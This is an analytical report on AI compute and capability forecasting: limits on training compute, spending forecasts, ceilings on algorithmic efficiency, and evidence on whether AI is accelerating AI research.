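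The model also has a "slowdown factor", which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell a language model's writing from a person's. Its median is 53, and it is unrelated to slower growth. A higher value lowers the estimate of the compute required, because a less accurate language model can then pass for a person over the same length of text.

With the default settings, the chance that enough compute is available for transformative AI is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The second half of the century adds only six percentage points, probably because in most of the remaining runs the limits slow growth before effective compute reaches the requirement. Epoch AI presented the results as the implications of extrapolation, not as its overall view.

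### Slowing compute in the AI Futures Model

Later models specify a path for compute growth year by year. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year and the leading company's share would grow 1.5 times a year. The leading company's compute would therefore grow 3.4 times a year, or 40-fold by December 2027, with no slowdown before then.

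The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced this with slower growth in both compute and the number of human researchers, because the group expected limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. The change delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, by about a year. Other changes delayed it by another four years. In reply to a reader, the group explained that its projected growth in compute and labour slows over time. Each further order of magnitude therefore takes longer than the last, which extends the late end of the forecast.

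Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which follows the group's then unpublished work, gives rates for such a path. Growth in global AI compute falls from 3.4 times a year historically to about 2.2 today and 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that make advanced chips. Through 2031, this is close to a damped trend with φ of about 0.8. If the damping continued after that, the world's compute would eventually level off at two to three times its 2031 level. Europe 2031 does not forecast that, but anyone who extends the path has to decide whether the growth rate keeps falling.

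A model can forecast a slowdown without assuming a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds a year of lead time for each tenfold increase in a company's compute. If this is the total delay, a stock of compute that would have grown tenfold every 17 months takes 29 months instead. Its growth falls from 5 to 2.6 times a year and stays at that rate. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies devote more of their compute to training.

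In the AI Futures Model, the assumed path of compute affects the forecast dates by changing how fast capability grows. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the group estimates is rising by 15 points a year. One of the group's methods extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points. If effective compute grew a third more slowly, the index would rise by 10 points a year, and revenue would take 18 months to grow tenfold instead of 12.

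Slower compute growth can also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a link strong enough that halving compute growth also halves growth in the time horizon. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would then double every 7.2 months. In the AI Futures Model, automation of AI research counteracts this effect, so a compute slowdown need not visibly slow capability growth.

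The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates a lot since December, but not its compute path. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had still not updated its compute and labour inputs, although Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, expected more investment than he had in December. The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any slowdown imposed by governments.

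### Is the ceiling only an opinion?

Critics can object that a ceiling in such a model is an opinion presented as a parameter. The example with two priors and the 40-year gap between Cotra's median and the median from the superforecasters' inputs both support this objection. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

An exponential is mathematically a logistic curve with L = ∞, or a damped trend with φ = 1, so the usual reply is that it also assumes a ceiling, at infinity. But a forecaster who extrapolates an exponential to 10^29 FLOP has to assume only that the ceiling is well above that threshold and that any slowdown starts late, which is a much weaker claim than a particular value of L. If growth is logistic, for example, a ceiling of 10^30 FLOP delays the date of reaching 10^29 by less than a month.

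That defence fails over longer periods. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the cost of the largest training run grows 3.3 times a year. Starting from $490 million for Grok 4, it would pass the 2023 gross world product before the end of 2035. For a forecast that far ahead, assuming no ceiling is a worse guess than almost any ceiling an analyst would choose.

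How much the objection matters therefore depends on the forecast's horizon and on where the ceiling comes from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent tests of influential compute-based models, including open sensitivity analyses and comparisons with outcomes. The simplest such test for a ceiling is to raise and lower it by an order of magnitude and publish the resulting dates. If the date hardly moves, the dispute over the ceiling does not matter for that forecast, but if it moves by years, analysts need evidence for the ceiling from outside the series. They can check a limit on spending against budgets and the size of the economy, but Epoch AI had to take its limit on algorithmic gains from a poll of its own staff.

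## What limits training compute, and when would each limit bind?

One way to find outside evidence for a ceiling is to split the growth of training compute into its parts (number of chips, chip speed, length of the run and utilisation) and ask how long each can keep growing. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the first three for large models since 2018.

| Part | Growth per year | Share of total growth | If it stops, growth of 5 times a year becomes |
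|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 40% | 3.0 times |
| Run length | 1.53 times | 33% | 3.3 times |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | 27% | 3.5 times |

The three rates multiply to about 3.65, less than the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured for total compute in the same analysis. The gap exists mainly because many developers disclose one of the three figures but not the others. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27 times a year. Utilisation may have contributed a further factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

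Growth in run length is the part of compute growth most likely to stop soon. A later Epoch AI analysis of 38 frontier language models released since 2020 found that training runs had lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It estimated that the longest run that makes economic sense is 8.6 months, and that developers would reach that length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

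If training runs stop getting longer and hardware keeps growing at the same pace, training compute grows about 3.6 times a year (5/1.4) instead of 5. Epoch AI states that longer runs accounted for a third of past growth. That fits the older figure of 1.53 better than 1.4, which accounts for only about a fifth of fivefold growth.

Extrapolating from Grok 4, training runs would reach 10^29 FLOP in October 2028 if they kept getting longer until then. If they stop lengthening in May 2027, the date moves to March 2029. If they had already stopped in August 2025, it would be August 2029. A stop in September 2029 would not change the date, because runs would already have reached 10^29 FLOP. To offset the slowdown, developers would have to expand their hardware fivefold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

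### Why the best run length is finite

A developer with a fixed budget and a deadline has to choose when to buy chips and start training. Starting early gives more months of computation, but starting late gives better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a formula. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on the deadline delivers effective compute proportional to

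L · e^(−gL)

In the product L·e^(−gL), L is the time spent computing and e^(−gL) is the penalty for committing to chips and methods that are L years old by the deadline. The derivative, (1 − gL)e^(−gL), is zero when L = 1/g, where the product is largest.

Epoch AI's current inputs are that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best training run length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew only twofold a year, the best length would be about a year, and if it grew sixfold, the best length would be under six months.

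Runs somewhat longer than the optimum do almost as well, however. A run of length L delivers gL · e^(1−gL) of the best possible result, so a 12-month run loses only 6%, but an 18-month run loses 30%. A developer with another reason to train for a year would therefore lose little by doing so, and that could postpone the slowdown by a year or more.

The formula also depends on what the developer can change during the run. If budgets are rising, a developer who waits has more money as well as better chips, so the best run is shorter. But a developer who can add new chips midway benefits from a rising budget without waiting. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer can add chips but not change the algorithm. With their 2022 inputs, the best run length in this case was 10.2 months.

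*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* examined 95 past runs and concluded that developers don't choose the run length that maximises computation per dollar. The average run used a chip released two and a half years earlier, and longer runs yielded more computation per dollar, which shouldn't happen if developers had already chosen the best length. The longest run in the data took six months, which is compatible with most versions of the limit but also with many other theories.

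In a reply, Epoch AI accepted that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still expected a limit of about a year on training runs to hold while hardware and algorithms improve at recent rates. This seems the right reading of the evidence. The model describes companies' behavior poorly, but a company that trained for two years would probably release something out of date.

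### Running out of other people's compute

The leading laboratories have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and a share cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025.

Its illustration starts with two laboratories using 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a factor of 4/3 a year, doubling after about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. If four or five laboratories grow this fast instead of two, they reach the limit of the world's compute sooner, because the top five may already have used almost half of it.

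The assumption that the world's total AI compute will triple every year now looks optimistic. If the total instead grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, as chip sales have since 2024, while Anthropic and OpenAI together still quadruple their compute each year, their combined share grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. That share would double in 18 months and reach 80% in three years. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that spending on compute was growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 a year at OpenAI.

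Once the share stops rising, the laboratories' compute can grow only as fast as world supply. Epoch AI calculated that growth of 4 times a year would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even as computation gets cheaper. Performance per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, so spending would have to grow about 2.7 times a year (4/1.5). From Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to rise to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is about a sixth of world output in 2023.

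The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Because better chips also multiply the computing power per dollar by 1.5 each year, these companies can buy roughly 2.5 times as much new computing power each year as the year before, which matches the recent pace of chip sales. If investment keeps rising at its recent pace, 2.5 times a year is a reasonable guess for the growth rate after the share limit binds.

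If training compute grows 5x a year until May 2027, 3.6x a year for the next two years and 2.5x a year after that, it will reach 10^30 FLOP in August 2031. It would get there in March 2030 if growth stayed at 5x a year.

Training also competes for chips with inference, the computation that answers users' requests. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each took about a third of AI's electricity. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the world's inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand grow about 10-fold. If a company responded by halving the share of its chips used for training, its largest training run would fall about five months behind the trend, which is the current doubling time.

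### What the 2024 study expected

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the best-known attempt to find the physical limits. It examines whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and estimates the largest training run that each of several resources would allow by then. The last column below shows when training runs would reach each range if compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4.

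| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Trend reaches the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 | May 2027 to June 2029 |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 | October 2027 to September 2030 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 | October 2028 to March 2031 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 | June 2028 to July 2033 |
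| Latency | | 3×10^30 to 10^32 | December 2030 to February 2033 |

These dates are too late where supply is still growing, because a developer who reaches 10^29 FLOP in 2028 can use only the power and chips available in 2028.

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power was likely to be the first constraint. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s and needed 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times more energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to save another factor of 2, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW.

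The power a training run needs depends on how long the run can last. The 6 GW figure assumes a run three times as long as Llama's 72 days, or about seven months, which is close to the economic limit. If competition forced developers to keep to 72 days, they would need about 17 GW.

The data estimate started from about 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, roughly 30 times the largest known training set. Models are usually scaled in proportion to their data, so 30 times more data means 30 times more parameters and 900 times more compute. Text alone would therefore allow about 8×10^28 FLOP. Images, video and audio raise the range, and the study left out AI-generated data, which might raise it much further.

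Latency is the most distant limit. Each training step processes the model's layers in order, which takes a minimum amount of time however many chips are available. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain point this adds little, and a larger model needs more steps.

The study noted that developers would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, but it discussed the economics only briefly and left open whether any developer would spend that much.

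### What has changed since

Chip production has grown faster than the study's scenario required. The study calculated that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so the world would need around 100 million if one company could get a fifth of them. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If that total keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will pass 100 million during 2027, about three years earlier than needed.

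The bottleneck in chip production has also changed. In 2024, Epoch AI expected production to be limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and by high-bandwidth memory. It expected wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, to be plentiful. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the largest cloud companies would spend more if there were enough factory capacity for advanced processors and memory.

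Manufacturers have responded partly by shifting capacity from other products to AI chips. According to a talk published by InfoQ, AI will take the vast majority of 3-nanometre production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, at the expense of smartphones. The 2024 study described such a shift as plausible but left it out of its main projection.

That source of extra supply can be used only once, so further growth requires more factories and lithography machines. Europe 2031 estimates that the machines in existence by 2031 could in theory produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. It forecasts a world total of only about 370 GW, up from 30 GW at the start of 2026, because other parts of the supply chain will limit production.

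Reports of delays are harder to interpret. Some articles claimed that half of the US data centres planned for 2026 were late or cancelled. SemiAnalysis disputed this. It said that its forecast of North American capacity for the end of 2026 had changed over six months by about 1% for sites that the large cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for shared sites. A forecaster who took the headlines as evidence of a break in the trend in 2026 would have been misled.

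Money has since become the more serious worry. On 13 November 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of global spending on AI chips, 11 days after its previous version. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) gives the new figures and the size of the cuts. The old figures below are calculated from these.

| Year | Old forecast | New forecast | Growth over the previous year |
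|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about $770 billion | $627 billion | 60% |
| 2028 | about $1,050 billion | $758 billion | 21% |
| 2029 | about $1,350 billion | $796 billion | 5% |
| 2030 | about $1,540 billion | $923 billion | 16% |

SemiAnalysis attributed its lower forecast mainly to slower growth in the AI laboratories' third-quarter revenue and to greater caution among lenders and shareholders about projects without a large cloud company behind them. It also factored in a delay to 5.8 GW of US data-centre capacity, which it linked to the result of the midterm elections. The firm still projects higher laboratory revenue than the market consensus, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026).

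The 40% cut in forecast spending overstates the cut in compute, because much of it comes from lower chip prices. The forecast for total silicon area in 2030 fell by only 15%. Silicon area is still forecast to grow by 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, before counting any improvement in performance per square millimetre. The revision therefore suggests slower growth in computing power from 2028 onwards, but not the near-standstill that the 2029 spending figure seems to show.

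SemiAnalysis cut its forecast again in December. 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the firm lowered its 2028 forecasts to $590 billion for spending and from 50.5 to 38 GW for new capacity outside China. The firm now expected spending of $726 billion in 2027, followed by a 19% fall in 2028. At the start of November it had expected 37% growth in 2028. But the two-year total was only 5% lower than in the mid-November version, so part of the drop in the 2028 forecast is spending that moved into 2027.

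Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that existing trends could continue to 2030. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

### Why the earliest limit comes sooner than any one of them

Growth in training compute slows when the first limit binds, so a slowdown before 2030 can be likely even if no single limit is likely to bind by then.

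If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that limit i has been reached by date t, and the limits are independent, the probability that none has been reached is

(1 − F₁(t)) · (1 − F₂(t)) · … · (1 − Fₙ(t))

Suppose there are four independent limits, and the date of each is normally distributed with a median of mid-2030 and a standard deviation of two years. The probability that none has been reached by mid-2030 is one in sixteen. The median date for the earliest of them is mid-2028, two years before the median for any single limit.

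The 2024 study's ranges give a similar result in FLOP. The table shows the chance that each resource would allow a run of a given size by 2030, assuming that each range is an 80% interval, symmetric on a logarithmic scale, and that developers can train across many sites.

| Size of run | Power | Chips | Data | Latency | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP | 65% | 90% | 87% | 100% | 51% |
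| 2×10^29 FLOP | 50% | 80% | 82% | 100% | 32% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 19% | 41% | 65% | 98% | 5% |

Power has the lowest median of the four limits, at 2×10^29 FLOP. The median for whichever limit turns out to be lowest is half that, about 10^29 FLOP, which training compute growing 5 times a year would reach five months sooner. Data has a median of about 3×10^30 FLOP, but its range is so wide that it is about as likely as chips to rule out a run of 2×10^29 FLOP.

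These probabilities are probably more pessimistic than the study implies, because Epoch AI described its supply estimates as conservative. The limits are also correlated, since strong demand for AI would bring more power stations and more chip factories, and a recession would hold back both. If the four dates in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.5, the median for the earliest would be about a year and a half before mid-2030 instead of two years. With perfect correlation, the gap would disappear.

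### Have investment and engineering moved the limits?

The usual reply is that companies have found ways around the limits forecasters announced in the past. The record gives this some support. *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, a review of old forecasts by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, compares an earlier projection of $125 billion for AI computing in 2027 with the firm's current figure of $720 billion. The firm attributes the largest misses to underestimating how quickly everything around the chips would have to expand.

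Training across several sites is the clearest case of an engineering solution. When there are two ways to get past a limit, the better one determines how high the limit is, so adding alternatives raises that limit just as adding limits lowers the overall cap on compute. In the 2024 study, the middle of the range for the power limit is about 5.5×10^28 FLOP for one campus and 2×10^29 FLOP for many sites. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it uses up this gain in about ten months.

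Developers already train models across multiple clusters, as Epoch AI reports Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. This has become more necessary because computing capacity at the largest single site is growing slightly more slowly than fivefold growth requires. Epoch AI reports that the single-site record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is a factor of 3.3 a year, while hardware has to contribute a factor of 3.6.

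Distance between data centres does not seem to be a serious obstacle. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km fibre-optic loop connecting data centres across the United States. Synchronising them would take at least 110 milliseconds per training step, which leaves time for 240 million steps in 300 days, enough for a run of 6×10^31 FLOP. Cable capacity would impose a tighter limit of 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 FLOP, but developers can lay more cables at modest cost.

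Power is also partly a financial constraint. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that companies could build gas and solar plants in under two years. But in the United States, new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants wait an average of five years to connect to the grid. To avoid these delays, developers have to generate electricity on site or find places with spare capacity.

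A shortage of investment would be much harder to work around than a shortage of power or chips, because the workarounds for those all depend on investment. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that by the middle of 2026, capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, as Epoch AI had projected. But that spending is already hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so it can't quadruple many more times. 456X Semi-AI reports that tighter financing has already slowed work on land, power and buildings for new data centres, which leaves less electricity for the chips.

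## How far can algorithmic efficiency rise, and does it slow when compute does?

Forecasters can estimate the limits on training compute from power supply, chip production and budgets. Algorithmic efficiency must also have a limit, because training a capable model always takes some computation, but they have no comparable way to estimate how far off it is. That limit is probably too distant to affect forecasts for the next few years, but a slowdown in compute growth could slow efficiency gains much sooner.

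### A ceiling estimated from the brain

The research organisation Forethought estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. It assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 FLOP, based on the increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each GPT-6 computation is about as useful as one in a brain, the model needs 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person needs to learn, so algorithmic efficiency could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

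Forethought then argues that a brain is far from the best possible learner. People spend little of their time on focused study, and much of what they learn from is of poor quality. Brains also evolved through blind search under biological constraints. Forethought adds 4 to 10 OOM for these reasons, so the total is 9 to 15 OOM, with a midpoint of 12. If efficiency triples each year, it would take 25 years to use up 12 OOM.

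Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the largest part of the total, the 4 to 10 OOM beyond the brain, is a judgement about learners that nobody has built. The brain comparison may also overstate the possible gains, because a lifetime of learning leaves out any abilities that evolution built in, which a model has to acquire during training. If training GPT-6 Astra took almost 10^27 FLOP, as Bhatia estimates, the gap to the brain is 3 OOM instead of 5, and the same reasoning gives a total of 7 to 13 OOM, with a midpoint of 10.

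Even so, a ceiling 10 OOM away hardly affects a five-year forecast. On a Gompertz curve, which slows from the start, efficiency growth would fall only from 3x to 2.4x a year in that time. The staff poll behind Epoch AI's 2023 model gave a much lower median of 5.2 OOM, which would mean an earlier slowdown. Forethought itself notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

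### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained models to test whether efficiency has a growth rate of its own. They began with ablations, replacing one component of a small modern transformer at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

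Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than half. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for innovations that could not be tested raised the total to about 76, compared with the 22,000 implied by Ho and colleagues' trend.

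To find the rest, the team trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Undoing the later refinements to the transformer made it less efficient by about the same factor at every size.

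Scaling laws explain how an advantage can grow like this. Suppose the reducible part of the prediction error falls as C^(−α) for the old design and as C^(−α′) for the new one, where C is training compute and α′ is larger than α. Setting the two errors equal gives the factor by which the new design saves compute:

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, f is a constant. If the new design has the larger exponent, the saving keeps growing as developers add compute.

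The team extrapolated its measurements to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, its figure for typical compute budgets in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Compute saved | Share of the total (log scale) | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% | yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% | yes |
| Other innovations | 2.6 times | 12% | no |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% | |

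Two changes whose value depends on scale produced 88% of the gain. A developer with only 10^16 FLOP would have seen a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from a decade of Moore's law.

This makes it risky to extrapolate a single efficiency rate. In the paper's example, developers keep training the same modern type of transformer while their compute grows 4.1-fold a year. The model's efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, although nobody has invented anything new, and does not rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer. These figures imply that the advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.35. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the 63% would drop to about 37%, and if compute doubled every 20 months, to about 15%.

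Ho and colleagues had considered the same possibility and rejected it. When they let the scaling exponents in their equation change over time, the estimated changes were tiny. A version in which all progress came through the exponents predicted unseen results about as badly as a version with no progress. But compute rose with publication year in their data, so it would be easy to mistake a benefit of scale for progress over time. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Parker Whitfill suggesting that correcting for this could reduce the estimated gains about tenfold.

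Experiments that vary compute while holding the design fixed are better evidence on this point, though the exact factors are doubtful because the team extrapolated from very small models across several orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and does not test improvements in training data.

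### How a compute break becomes an efficiency break

Researchers also need compute to find new methods in the first place, and some improvements look so unimpressive in small experiments that a laboratory may need large ones to recognise them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

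A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and k is a constant. λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency, g_A = k · A^(−β) · E^λ. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how that rate changes:

(dg_A/dt) / g_A = λ · g_E − β · g_A

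where g_E is the growth rate of experimental compute. Efficiency growth speeds up if λ · g_E is larger than β · g_A and slows down if it is smaller, so it settles where the two are equal:

g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is therefore proportional to that of experimental compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. If experimental compute keeps growing at half its old rate, efficiency will eventually grow at half its old rate too.

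Epoch AI's rates of 5 times a year for compute and 3 times for efficiency imply a ratio λ/β of about 0.68 (ln 3 / ln 5), if experimental compute grows as fast as training compute. Efficiency growth would fall from 3 to 1.9 times a year if compute growth slowed to 2.5 times a year, and to 1.3 times if compute doubled every 20 months. If λ is 1, about half of this adjustment happens in the time experimental compute takes to double, which is nine months at growth of 2.5 times a year. An efficiency break would therefore follow a compute break by a year or so, and forecasters would detect it even later because efficiency data are sparse.

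### What a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon

Whitfill and his co-authors applied the model to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and efficiency. Both the horizon and compute had grown at steady rates for years. In the model, that is possible only if the horizon is a power of effective compute, so the horizon's growth rate must also be proportional to that of compute.

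They tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share their algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. They measured horizons on METR's tasks for Llama and inferred the rest from benchmark scores. Ten times more compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after a correction for models whose training compute was poorly split between model size and data. The line flattened slightly for the largest models, and they did not consider evidence from two families decisive.

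The same slope gives a central estimate of 3.5 times a year for efficiency growth, including post-training. This is close to other estimates, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year.

For the forecast, the team reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates of its spending. They had to guess at some of the chips, prices and utilisation rates to convert dollars into FLOP. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, published by The Information, and after that they assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute growth stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

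| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | about 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if extra compute brings diminishing returns | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after it. If the growth rate falls from g₁ to g₂, the delay is the growth still needed when the slowdown begins, multiplied by (1/g₂ − 1/g₁). Models reach a given task length at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so a slowdown would delay the 80% milestone more.

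The horizon has since grown much faster than on either path. At METR's old pace of one doubling every seven months, counting from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, it would have reached one week around the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached about a work week in METR's results from November 2026. This is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality between compute growth and horizon growth. Under that assumption, shortening the doubling time from 7 to 3.6 months would require compute to grow about 23-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and no public record of compute shows growth close to that. The result does not test what a compute slowdown would do, because the projected slowdown has not begun.

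### If researchers are the constraint

The proportional result rests on the assumption that progress depends on experimental compute and is never limited by a shortage of research labour. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without needing more chips. Their forecast would hold only until such a process began.

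They also tried a version in which human researchers matter. Efficiency growth then becomes

g_A = (λ/β) · [(1 − α) · g_E + α · g_L]

where g_L is the growth rate of research labour and α is its weight. They took rough values for OpenAI from other work: an α of 0.67, a λ/β of 0.95 and staff growing 1.6 times a year. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human labour made little difference to the forecast.

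If AI systems can do research, the supply of research labour could grow much faster than a company can hire. With the same values as before, efficiency grows 2.2 times a year when compute grows 5 times a year. If compute growth slowed to 2.5 times a year, efficiency growth would fall to 1.8 times. To keep it at 2.2, research labour would have to grow about 2.25 times a year instead of 1.6. AI could plausibly supply the difference, so the forecast depends heavily on how much research AI is already doing.

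### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

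METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
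| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The baseline period already includes most of the acceleration that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, so this would be a further break in the trend. METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

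Much of the evidence for the apparent break also comes from models that outsiders can't examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, and that only the scores of unreleased models rule this out. The benchmarks are also running out of difficult questions, which makes recent scores less reliable.

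Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

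Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, the subject of this section. METR took no payment for the work, but one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### How large would the efficiency break be?

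For capability to advance twice as fast while training compute grows at its old pace, efficiency must grow more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that it must grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the factor is 2 + g_C/g_A, where g_C is the logarithmic growth rate of training compute and g_A is the earlier logarithmic growth rate of efficiency. Epoch AI's growth rates of 5 times a year for compute and 3 times a year for efficiency give a factor of 3.5.

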